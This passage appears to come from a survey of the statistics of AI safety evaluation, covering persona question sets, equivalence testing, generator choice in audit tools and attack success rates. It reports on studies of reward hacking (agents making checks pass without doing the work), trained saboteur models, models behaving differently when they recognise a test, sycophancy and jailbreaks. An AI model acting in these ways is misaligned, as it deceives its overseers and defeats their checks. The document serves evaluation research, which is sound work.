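The set is old, but researchers still use it. Dhoot and colleagues used five of its categories to check their training for side effects, and found a stronger preference for immediate reward in all four models. Researchers have also built newer tests from its questions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of moral dilemmas whose creators had Claude 3.5 Sonnet expand 1,040 of these questions into ten scenarios each.

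In 2024, researchers in an AI safety mentoring programme gave the human-written and model-written questions to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. If the two sets were interchangeable, each model should have scored about the same on both. The average gap across the categories was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku. The largest gap was in power-seeking, where Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

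The researchers ran everything four times and compared the averages with Welch's *t*-test, which divides a difference by its standard error without assuming that both groups vary equally:

*t* = (average 1 − average 2)/√(*s*₁²/4 + *s*₂²/4)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the four scores on each set. At least 14 of the 16 categories showed a significant difference. Even a small difference can be significant on this test, because the formula includes only the variation between repeated runs of the same questions. If the four scores on each set had a standard deviation of 1 point, a gap of 1.7 points would be significant.

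The size of the gaps is stronger evidence. An average category has roughly 500 human-written and 1,000 model-written questions. If the questions were independent, chance variation in which ones were written would rarely separate the two scores by more than about 5 points, but the average gaps are 14 and 23 points.

The questions had many mechanical faults, so the human-written and model-written sets did not necessarily measure different traits. Human-written questions had up to eight options, while model-written ones had two. A target that chose at random would match the behaviour half the time on the model-written set, but less often on human-written questions where only one of many options counted. Some model-written questions had hints in the options that revealed the power-seeking answer. Others consisted of answer choices with no question, and some appeared more than ten times.

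The researchers also found that the whole answer key was inverted in the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories. If the inversion affected only one of the two sets and was still uncorrected when they calculated the rates, Haiku's true gap on power-seeking was about 13 points instead of 63, because either the 88% should have been 12% or the 25% should have been about 75%.

### Were the human questions better?

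To check whether the human-written questions deserved to be the standard, the 2024 researchers had GPT-4o mini rate every question from 1 to 10 for how well it tested its category. The model-written questions averaged 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2. The examples that Anthropic's researchers had written to guide the generator averaged 7.5, also below the model-written questions.

The ratings depend on the rubric, which capped questions that ask directly about a preference at 7 and reserved higher marks for realistic situations in which the answer implies a preference. They are also averages, and a set that averaged 8.1 still contained the faults described above. But they leave little reason to prefer the human questions by default. When two sets disagree and neither is a trusted standard, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong.

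Another check, which the researchers called limit testing, comes closer to testing whether the questions measure the same trait. They told GPT-4o mini to answer as badly as possible according to the category's definition, and then as well as possible. If the questions are sound, the rate of matching answers should rise from near zero to near 100%. If it hardly changes, *b* in the earlier formula is close to zero, and the score cannot measure the trait however many questions there are.

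The researchers' generated questions had a wider range than the originals in most categories. The self-awareness categories did badly because many of their "unaware" answers required the model to pose as a human, for instance by claiming to love spicy food, and the model did not do so even when told to. The result also depends on how the evaluator words the instruction to behave badly. An automatic search for better wording extended the limit by up to 35 points in some categories.

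The researchers also converted each question into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a simple classifier on these lists. The classifier separated human-written from model-written power-seeking questions with 99% accuracy, but it may have relied partly on formatting, because the human questions had a uniform layout and the model-written ones did not. Even if the two sets are easy to tell apart, they could still give every target the same score.

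### Closing the gap by matching topics

The researchers then generated new questions with a 2024 model, using Anthropic's original category definitions and examples. The average gap between human-written and model-written questions fell to 2 or 3 points, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 70%, but only after the researchers extracted the main topics from the human-written questions and told the generator to write about them. For power-seeking, the topics included supervision, the appeal of power and the US presidency.

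This suggests that much of the original gap came from what the questions were about. A target model may say that it would advise a president but would not escape supervision, so a set's power-seeking score depends on how many questions of each kind it contains, and the category label does not determine that mix.

The researchers left the topic instructions out of their final datasets because the human questions did not cover everything they wanted to test. That was reasonable, but it meant the generated questions no longer closely matched the human ones, so the published replacements may not give the same scores as the originals.

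Questions on the same topic may not be interchangeable if they take different forms. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote questions about 12 tendencies of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests. For each tendency, 20 items were statements that the model rated from 1 to 5, and five were short scenarios with four possible responses. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Scores on the statements were very repeatable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between runs. But the models' ranking on the statements was unrelated to their ranking on the scenarios (average correlation −0.07), so the two kinds of item apparently did not measure the same trait.

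### Whether persona answers predict behaviour

Most research from 2025 and 2026 finds a weak connection between how a model answers persona questions and how it behaves. If there were no connection, the questions would be of limited use even if they were perfectly interchangeable.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models human personality questionnaires and then tasks that measured risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on humans would predict, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised the agreeableness it reported but hardly changed its sycophancy.

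Contreras's items describe things that chatbots do, which avoids the objection that human personality traits are the wrong thing to ask a chatbot about. Contreras also collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests from the same 25 models, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and what people saw was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For guardedness, meaning caution and a tendency to refuse, the correlation was −0.14. Noisy ratings cannot explain this result, since human raters and judge models agreed fairly well about which models were guarded (0.63). Wordiness had the highest correlation at 0.40, but with only 25 models its interval included zero.

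Another objection is that broad traits predict particular actions poorly even in people. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards the specific task that followed. They varied settings such as temperature and the system prompt, and checked whether a model's answers and behaviour changed together. The table shows the average correlations.

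| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

When the questionnaire and the behavioural test were in separate conversations, the link between answers and behaviour mostly held for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly consistent whether the conversations were shared or separate (correlation 0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour was not (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had been influencing the behaviour when both were in the same conversation. Real users do not start with a questionnaire, so the separate conversations are the relevant test. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation in that test.

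A model could also give accurate answers without knowing anything specific to itself. *Strangers to Themselves* had models predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. Their answers to general questions about themselves had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test items. But asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave a correlation of 0.28, so the improvement seems to come from knowledge of how AI assistants usually behave.

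*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) suggests why a model may not predict its own actions well. It would have to know how it behaves in situations that its training data hardly describe, and developers do not usually train models to make such predictions. The paper also mentions a contrary result, that a model fine-tuned on its own responses predicts them better than other models fine-tuned on the same responses.

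The strongest evidence for persona questions is in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), which covers 15 models. Fine-tuning had made some of them harmful, and some of those had then been trained further to correct this. Ranking the models by the harmful intentions they stated gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the harm in their output (correlation 0.90). However, these models differed from one another far more than ordinary commercial models do, which makes a correlation easier to find. Persona questions may therefore be able to identify a badly corrupted model but not the safer of two normal ones.

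Adding a neutral answer option to a persona question also makes it a different question. Mahajan and colleagues asked 24 models which of two values they preferred in the abstract, then had them choose between actions in dilemmas where the values conflicted. When the models had to pick a side both times, Llama 3.1 405B's stated ranking of values correlated at about 0.2 with the ranking its choices implied. When they could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, its correlation rose to about 0.7, because only firm preferences counted. Offering the same options in the dilemmas pushed the correlation close to zero or below it for many models, since they rarely committed to an action.

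Behavioural tests are not automatically better than persona questions. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) cites a large study of people in which questionnaires about risk agreed with each other, but behavioural tests of risk-taking agreed only weakly with the questionnaires and with one another. An evaluator who replaces persona questions with acted-out scenarios therefore still has to check whether one set of scenarios can stand in for another.

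### Testing for equivalence

Evaluators often wrongly treat an old suite and a new one as interchangeable because they find no significant difference between them. A small enough test will miss almost any difference. Suppose a target is flagged on 30 of 100 old questions and 38 of 100 new ones. The difference of 8 points is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from −5 to +21, so the new questions could easily be 15 points harder.

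To run an equivalence test, the evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The test assumes that the real difference is at least that large, rather than zero as in an ordinary significance test, and rejects this assumption only if the data provide enough evidence against it. The usual version runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction, each at the 5% level. This is the same as calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking that all of it lies inside the margin.

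With a margin of 5 points, the test does not show that the suites above are equivalent either, because the 90% interval for their difference runs from −3 to +19 points. 100 questions per suite are too few to tell. With 10,000 questions in each suite and rates of 30% and 32%, the interval would run from about 0.9 to 3.1 points. The difference would be statistically significant, but the suites would still count as equivalent because the whole interval is within the 5-point margin.

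An evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the data. If they see a difference of 6 points and then decide that 10 would be acceptable, they haven't tested whether the questions are interchangeable.

An example from education shows how much an average can hide. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) used 1,071 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the official bank for the SAT, a US college admissions test. Two models each wrote a counterpart to every question, using its listed skill and difficulty and a textbook passage. The same two models then rated all three sets of questions from 1 to 5 on 24 criteria. A criterion passed only if all three pairs of sets were equivalent on it, within a margin of 0.2 standard deviations.

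Overall quality was nearly identical. One judge gave the official questions an average of 4.80 and the two generated sets 4.89 and 4.82. Yet the sets tested as equivalent on only 9 to 12 of the 24 criteria, depending on the judge and the method of analysis. They were equivalent on factual accuracy and the absence of duplicate options, but not on how well a question's difficulty matched its label or how plausible the wrong answers were. With about 1,000 questions per set, imprecision is unlikely to explain these results. Where equivalence failed, it was often because the generated questions scored higher than the official ones, which may reflect the judges' bias toward their own style.

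The study compares opinions about these questions, and no student answered any of them, so even 24 passes out of 24 would not have shown that students would get the same marks on each set. For a safety suite, the measure to compare across sets is the target's elicitation rate.

The margin should depend on the decision. If a model must stay under 10%, a margin of 5 points is already generous. To have an 80% chance of passing when there is no real difference, the standard error of the difference must be no larger than:

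margin/(1.645 + 1.28)

For a margin of 5 points, the standard error of the difference between the sources must be 1.7 points. At a rate of 30%, reaching that takes about 1,440 independent questions from each source. If scores on suites of 100 questions vary with a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the earlier invented example, it takes about 44 suites, or 4,400 questions, from each source.

By this standard, the gap of 2 or 3 points after topic matching is encouraging but incomplete evidence. The final datasets from 2024 had about 180 questions per category. If the topic-matched datasets were the same size, chance alone would produce an average gap of 2 or 3 points between sets that measured the same thing. But for any single category, the 90% interval would extend up to 7 points on either side of the observed difference. The 16 categories together suggest that the match was good, but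 no single category could show that the sets agreed to within 5 points.

An evaluator also has to run the test on several targets. If new questions raise one target's rate by 10 points and lower another's by 10, the average difference is zero even though the suites are not interchangeable. Interchangeability therefore requires every target to pass, which is strict but also guards against differential item functioning (DIF).

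### Linking runs with frozen anchor items

Evaluators can compare scores from suites that aren't equivalent if they can measure how much harder the new one is. Educational testers do this with *anchor items*, a fixed set of questions that appears in every version of a test alongside new ones. A change in anchor scores reflects a change in the test takers, and any further change in scores on the new questions reflects the difficulty of those questions.

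Safety evaluators can strengthen the design by keeping a reference target as well, such as an open model whose weights they have saved. In this invented example, they run the reference and a new target on both kinds of item:

| Target | Frozen anchors flagged | Fresh items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reference target | 20% | 32% |
| New target | 10% | 30% |

The reference model has not changed, but its odds of being flagged are 1.9 times as high on the fresh items as on the anchors, so the fresh items are more provocative. Dividing the new target's odds on the fresh items by 1.9 predicts a rate of 18.5% on the anchors, but the actual rate is 10%. The new target may have seen the anchors in training, or the fresh items may expose a weakness specific to it. The discrepancy could easily be chance with 100 items of each kind, but it would deserve an investigation with 400 of each.

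Without the reference target, an evaluator could not tell whether the fresh items were harder or the new target had memorised the anchors. The evaluator can also rerun the reference target to detect changes in the judge. If the reference target's rate on the anchors was 20% last year and is well above that now, something other than the target has changed.

Anchors need to work the same way for every target. For each language, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses as its anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. It uses these to put English and that language on a common scale, then checks individual questions for DIF. An evaluator could do the same with model families in place of languages. The anchors should also cover the same topics as the rest of the suite, since results on the 2022 power-seeking questions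 varied so much with the mix.

Educational practice is a poor guide to how many anchor questions a safety evaluation needs. Exam boards can manage with a few dozen because thousands of students answer each one, but a safety evaluator may have only two target models. With 20 anchors and a rate of 20%, the standard error for one target is about 9 percentage points, so the evaluator could not detect most changes.

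*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) recommends replacing average scores with ability estimates from item response theory, the group of statistical models that includes the log-odds formula above. These estimates adjust for the difficulty of the items each model received, so in principle they do not depend on the version of the test. This holds only if the items do not favour particular model families and are already on one scale, which requires shared items or shared targets. The method still needs these anchors, though it makes better use of them.

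Anchors also become less reliable over time. The 2022 persona questions have been public for four years, so a current model's answers may reflect text about them in its training data. Evaluators can keep anchors private and replace a few at each run with newer items that have already appeared alongside the rest. Freezing a conversational test fixes only the opening scenario, so changing the generator can shift the anchor scores too, and evaluators have to rerun the reference target with the new generator.

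## How the instructions and the generator model change the score

Evaluators who rerun a test normally keep the same seed configuration and generator. Any effect of those choices is then present in every suite, so it shifts the average score without widening the spread between suites, as a harsh judge does. To measure that effect, an evaluator has to change the instructions or the generator and test the same target again.

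### Political questions from four generators

In Bloom, researchers can have one model write the scenarios and another act them out. Gupta and colleagues varied the model for each job separately.

Four models received the same instructions to write 100 single-turn scenarios testing a target for political bias. Another model then labelled each question by type, topic and slant. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for the target's opinion, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. Grok 4 wrote far more questions with a strong Democratic slant than the other three, Kimi K2 wrote more with a strong conservative slant, and nearly all of GPT-5's were neutral. The mix of topics hardly differed between the four suites, so an evaluator who checked only the topics would have thought them equivalent.

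Changing the generator's settings also shifted the political slant of its questions. Given two example questions, one from each side of politics, the generator wrote more charged questions on both sides. When it could search the web and its prompt pointed to the two main US parties' websites, it wrote mostly neutral questions about policy. With extended reasoning switched off, it wrote questions that were spread almost evenly across the political spectrum.

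Gupta and colleagues did not report how these differences affected any target's score, but the scores probably did change. A target that gives slanted answers only to charged questions would look biased on Grok 4's suite and balanced on GPT-5's. Comparing suites from several generators would not have revealed that every configuration produced few questions about culture, one of the three types the researchers were looking for.

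### The same scenarios with a different simulated user

Gupta and colleagues tested the acting step on three of the altered models from their validation test, each a Claude model given a known quirk by a hidden system prompt. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote 50 scenarios for each quirk, four models acted them out, and Opus 4.1 judged all the transcripts.

One of the quirks, "increasing pep", makes the model more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. On the 10-point scale, the altered model scored about 6 points higher than the unaltered one with three of the generators, but only about 1 point higher with GPT-5. The altered model had the same instructions every time, so GPT-5 failed to bring out a behaviour that was there. An evaluator who used only GPT-5 could have rerun the test many times, got consistent results, and wrongly concluded that the model barely had the quirk.

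Opus 4.1 was best at separating the altered models from their baselines, but it had also written the scenarios and judged the results, which may have helped it. Gupta and colleagues had the impression that GPT-5 was better at simulating technical environments such as coding tasks. The best generator therefore probably depends on the behaviour, and a generator that passes a check on one behaviour may still miss another.

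### Whether rankings survive a change of settings

If a change of settings moved every target's score by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same. Gupta and colleagues checked this for self-preference with four Claude models. They varied one setting at a time, ranked the models at each level, and measured agreement with Kendall's *W*. Kendall's τ compares two rankings, while *W* covers any number. If *m* rankings cover *n* models, and *R* is the sum of one model's ranks, then:

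*W* = 12 × the sum over models of (*R* − average *R*)² / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

Identical rankings give a *W* of 1. A *W* of 0 means that every model's ranks add up to the same total. Random rankings give 1/*m* on average, so *W* is usually above zero even without real agreement.

| Setting | Levels | *W* | Average *W* for random rankings | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example transcripts | 0 to 4 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
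| Conversation length | 1, 2, 5 and 10 turns | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Reasoning effort | four levels | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The *p*-value is the probability that unrelated rankings would agree at least this well. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the rankings were mostly robust to the number of examples and the length of the conversation, but more sensitive to the generator's reasoning effort. Opus 4.1 may also have judged with the same effort setting, so some of that sensitivity could come from the judge.

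Even the two higher values are weak evidence of a consistent ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of self-preference in nearly every configuration. If it had ranked last every time and the other three models had been in random order, *W* would have averaged 0.68 for five rankings and 0.70 for four, slightly above the observed values. The experiment therefore supports the claim that Sonnet 4.5 was the least self-preferring of the four, but provides little evidence about the order of the others. Sonnet 4.5's position was less consistent across levels of reasoning effort, where *W* would have been at least 0.6 if it had been alone in last place at all four levels.

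One example transcript raised the rates, and further examples of the same kind added little. Without examples, Opus 4.1 wrote looser scenarios, such as one asking the target to rank three anonymous research abstracts, one of which described a training method like Claude's. Longer conversations tended to lower the rates because the target could take back a biased first answer.

### Audits with extra reading material

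Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how much a score depends on what the generator has read. They used Petri to audit coding agents for three behaviours:

- harmful compliance, in which the agent builds something harmful because the request looks like part of an ordinary task
- reward hacking, in which it makes a project's automatic checks report success without doing the work
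- sycophancy, in which it endorses a faulty code change under pressure from the user

GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 were the generators, and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were the targets, giving four pairs. The generator had up to 60 turns per audit. In some audits it had no extra material. In others it could use either the real codebase of a small open-source tool that checks database scripts or transcripts of the target taking a published benchmark for a similar behaviour. Slater and colleagues ran about 20 audits for each combination and averaged the scores of three judge models. The table gives the averages for reward hacking, on a scale from 1 to 10.

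| Generator | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

When Grok 4.5 is the target, its average scores range from 1.3 to 9.1, although the description of the behaviour was the same throughout. A reader could conclude that it almost never cheats or that it nearly always does, depending on which row and column they look at.

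Changing only the generator changed the score a lot. With no extra material, Grok 4.5 averaged 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol tested it (95% interval 1.1 to 2.6) and 4.8 when another copy of Grok 4.5 did (3.7 to 5.9). These intervals cover only variation between repeated audits, because all the audits of a behaviour started from the same written description.

### Reading the odds ratios

Slater and colleagues summarise the effect of each kind of material as an odds ratio. A 50% chance corresponds to odds of 1, and a 20% chance to odds of 0.25. Their statistical model treats the scores as ordered steps and assumes that the material multiplies the odds of exceeding every step by the same number:

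odds of scoring above *k* with the material = odds ratio × odds of scoring above *k* without it

Across the four pairs, the odds ratio for reward hacking was 0.28 with the codebase (95% interval 0.15 to 0.52) and 24.7 with the transcripts (12 to 49). If half of the audits without extra material score above 5, the statistical model predicts that 22% would do so with the codebase and 96% with the transcripts. If only one in ten do, it predicts 3% and 73%. An odds ratio of about 25 therefore raises the share roughly twofold in the first case and sevenfold in the second, not 25-fold.

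The pooled figure for the codebase combines very different results. The odds ratio was 0.03 when Grok 4.5 tested itself and 0.23 when it tested DeepSeek. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the generator, both intervals included 1, the value that indicates no effect. Those pairs averaged 1.7 without the codebase, so there was almost no room for a decrease. The transcripts raised scores in all four pairs, with odds ratios from 15 to 70.

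### Why the transcripts raised the scores

Most of the rise came from the abstract of the benchmark's paper, which the generator had seen along with the transcripts. Slater and colleagues found this by running another 20 audits per pair in which the generator saw only the abstract. Most of the rise therefore didn't depend on the generator learning the target's weaknesses from its past behaviour.

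The abstract describes coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The original instructions specified what behaviour to look for but not how to set up such a situation. The generator therefore seems to have learned how to set up these situations better, rather than learning about the particular target. The transcripts may have helped a little more, especially in audits of Grok 4.5.

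A second experiment fits this explanation. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) contains five reward-hacking instructions that tell the generator to include an impossible test. When Slater and colleagues used those instructions with their own four pairs, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, probably because the instructions already gave the generator that idea. A library of real codebases still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs.

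### The other two behaviours

Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect of either kind of material on harmful compliance or sycophancy, but the effects differed between pairs. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the generator, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy score from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. DeepSeek looked clearly more sycophantic than Grok without the codebase but scored slightly lower with it, though that small difference could be chance. Anthropic advises using Petri's scores only to compare models, which works only if the configuration affects the models about equally.

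The harmful-compliance results are also incomplete because Slater and colleagues left out GPT-5.6 Sol's pairs. The model's safeguards had flagged the auditing work as a cybersecurity risk and blocked it, except when the generator had the codebase. A generator's safety training can thus determine which tests an evaluator can run.

A generator might also write tests that favor its own model. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) calls this inflation of a model's scores on its own tests test-set self-bias, and *Silencer* (2025) attributes it to several causes. The audits show no consistent sign of it. With no extra material, Grok 4.5's tests gave Grok 4.5 a lower sycophancy score than GPT-5.6 Sol's tests did (2.4 against 3.4) but a much higher reward hacking score. GPT-5.6 Sol was never a target, so we don't know whether its tests would favor it.

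### Generators that search for failures

Instructions often tell the generator to find misbehaviour, which can change what it tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had target models act as research assistants inside an AI company. They told the generator, "Your ultimate goal as an auditor is to find misalignment". The generator sometimes made the task objectionable in scenarios meant to be harmless. For example, it turned a project to improve a model's mathematics into one that taught the model to solve students' homework instead of helping them learn, and targets sometimes refused to take part.

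When Souly and colleagues then removed that line and some related wording, refusals fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5. An evaluator therefore can't correct for this kind of pressure by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

Some generators search for failures systematically. In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 propose topics for harmful requests, write a few requests on each and check how often a model complied. They added the results to GPT-4's prompt so that it could propose topics with higher failure rates in the next round. After ten rounds, the tested models complied with 38% of the requests on average, compared with 28% for HarmBench and 8% for XSTest, two existing collections. Human reviewers agreed that 98.4% of the requests were harmful, so harmless questions do not explain the higher rate.

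The 38% rate is for topics that the search kept because models failed on them. The rate would probably be lower for a generator that does not search. Li and colleagues tested this only for questions about history, economics and science, measuring difficulty by the best model's error rate. For history, that error rate was 44% with the search, 26% when GPT-4 proposed topics without seeing earlier results, and 10% on existing tests. Model rankings also changed. Gemini Pro fell from an average rank of 6 on existing economics tests to 16 on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. But some reordering was inevitable because the search for knowledge questions explicitly rewarded topics that produced unusual rankings.

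Searching can also inflate a score through chance alone. Suppose a target fails 20% of the time on every topic, and a generator tries 20 topics with ten requests each. The worst topic will show a failure rate of about 45% on average. Fresh requests on that topic would bring the estimate back to 20%, so evaluators should never report a rate from the same requests they used to choose the topic. If the chosen topic really is harder than average, the new estimate would be accurate for that topic but still too high for the whole range.

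Ahlqvist and colleagues show the same trade-off in Petri. They gave the generator 235 turns to try several versions of each audit, instead of up to 30 turns for one version. The most concerning version of each audit scored higher than both the ordinary audits and audits that used a similar amount of computing to make the conversation realistic, but it was less realistic than the latter group. The choice of method can change the score even more. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a harm score of 13.0 under Petri and 82.1 under a different generator and test environment in *ANCHOR* (2026).

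### Scenarios that look like tests

A generator can also bias the score by writing scenarios that the target recognises as artificial. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, point out that a target may do things it would not do to real people if it recognises that it is in a simulation, so the test overstates its misbehaviour. If it realises that someone is testing its conduct, it may instead behave better than usual, and the test understates its misbehaviour.

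Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges on eight models with Petri and checked how often the models said their tool results were fabricated or raised the possibility of an alignment test. In 89% of rollouts, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and each of the other models in less than 10%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of rollouts, while newer Anthropic models did so much more often and also took fewer forbidden actions. The researchers therefore could not confidently attribute the newer models' better scores to better alignment, and more suites from the same generator would have had the same problem.

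A target probably recognises tests more often than its written output shows. Kissane and colleagues use a different measure, the realism win rate. They show a judge model one audit and one real conversation and ask it which is real. The win rate is how often the judge picks the audit, so 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart. In reward-hacking audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the win rate was 4.6% with ordinary Petri and 32.8% after the generator received real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases.

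The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated, which seems to conflict with the lower scores that Slater and colleagues got from a codebase. The grading may explain some of the difference, because Kissane and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about each transcript. When Slater and colleagues used yes-or-no grading in their repeat of the experiment, the scores still tended to fall, but not significantly. The two studies also tested different models, and realism may not affect every model in the same way.

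It is also unclear whether realism caused the lower scores in *Audit tools of the trade*. The judges' realism ratings rose clearly with the codebase in the two pairs where reward hacking fell, which suggests that the targets behaved better in more believable settings. But Slater and colleagues note that a fixed codebase may also have left the generator less freedom to invent a situation that tempts the target to cheat. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the temptation the same and making only the surrounding files more realistic.

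Realistic files and tools are not enough if the scenario itself reveals that it is a test. Kissane and colleagues tried a scenario in which the target learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. With real materials, the win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the instruction to be more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials raised it to 19.3%. The post *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* reports a similar problem with sycophancy audits. A tool made single messages harder to distinguish from real ones, but whole conversations still looked artificial because of their plot and harmful subject.

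Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task itself may be less of a problem than suspicion caused by a poor simulation. If real users bring the same task, the target may be just as suspicious of them, so the test would still represent its behaviour in use. Kissane and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When they compared real conversations with each other, the judge tended to mistake those with harmful requests for tests. The argument doesn't apply to situations that have never occurred in real use, such as a large-scale attempt to sabotage an AI company.

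Removing suspicious rollouts only partly corrects for targets recognising tests. Gupta and colleagues did this for 150 self-preference tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, dropping any that the judge rated at least 7 out of 10 for being unrealistic, invalid or recognised by the target as a test. The elicitation rate rose slightly, as expected if recognition had made the target behave better. But a target can recognise a test without saying so, and those rollouts stay in. Recognition can also be missed in Petri because the generator may roll back a conversation when the target voices suspicion. Souly and colleagues therefore report suspicion separately for the final version of each conversation, for any version, and as an average over all versions.

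### Finding failures or producing them

A new generator may raise a target's score because it is better at finding failures that already exist, or because it produces the behaviour that its instructions describe. The increasing-pep experiment is a clear case of the first, since the researchers knew the quirk was there and GPT-5 missed it. The altered homework task is closer to the second, because the generator created the reason for the refusal. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite another likely case of the second, a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to almost zero.

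Many results reflect both the target's own behavior and the generator's choice of tasks. In the reward-hacking audits with the benchmark abstract, the target did cheat, but the generator had learned to set tasks that an agent could not complete honestly. The higher score is therefore good evidence of how the target behaves when a task is impossible, but poor evidence of how often it will cheat in ordinary work, where most tasks are possible.

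The best way to tell the two apart is to run the old and new generators on a model altered to have a known behaviour and on its unaltered original. If the new generator raises only the altered model's score, it is finding more of the behaviour that is there. If it raises both scores by the same amount, it may be producing the failures itself. In the Bloom test described earlier, the altered model scored higher than the original for nine of ten quirks. The result was about the same whether or not the generator had seen example transcripts of the quirk, so the generator was not simply copying examples.

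This method needs an unaltered model that lacks the quirk being tested, but for the tenth quirk, self-promotion, the unaltered model promoted itself just as much as the altered one. A higher score for the unaltered model would therefore not have shown that the generator was producing failures. A stricter test would use a model trained to misbehave only under a known condition, such as when a user mentions a deadline. Researchers could then count how many failures the generator missed and how many appeared without the condition.

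Quirks that come from a system prompt are also easy to detect because they appear in so many conversations. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. Petri then produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. A researcher who did not know which model was which read the reports and a selection of transcripts, and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

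The automated scores and summary alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had caught the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it didn't stand out in the averages, partly because the two harmless models also misbehaved in many small ways. If sabotage raises the score from 1 to 10 in one transcript out of a hundred, the average rises by only 0.09. All three saboteurs would have stood out against the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved less.

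Evaluators can learn more by changing one part of the test at a time. They can keep the scenarios and replace the model that acts them out, as Gupta and colleagues did, or keep the scenarios and that model but remove the instruction to find misbehaviour. A failure that persists through these changes is more likely to reflect the target's own tendencies. To find out how common the failure is, evaluators need to compare the results with real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe projects that replay real conversations and let the tested model write the next reply. If a generated suite produces a much higher failure rate than these replays on the same kind of task, the generator's choice of situations probably explains much of the difference.

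## Adaptive red-teaming and attack success rates

In red-teaming, a person or a model tests a target by trying to make it misbehave. With language models, this often means looking for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get the target to fulfil a harmful request it would normally refuse. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of requests on which the judge decides the attack worked. This resembles one of Bloom's elicitation rates, but many attacks involve dozens or thousands of attempts at each request, and the request counts as a success if any attempt works. The score then describes the target's worst response out of many instead of its typical one.

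### What the best of N attempts estimates

Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt at a particular request succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *N* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Averaging over requests, which the symbol E stands for, gives:

success rate with *N* attempts = 1 − E[(1 − *p*)^*N*]

With one attempt, this is the average of *p*. With more attempts, it also depends on how much *p* varies between requests. The three invented targets in the table all have an average *p* of 5%.

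| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every request | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% on half the requests, zero on the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |
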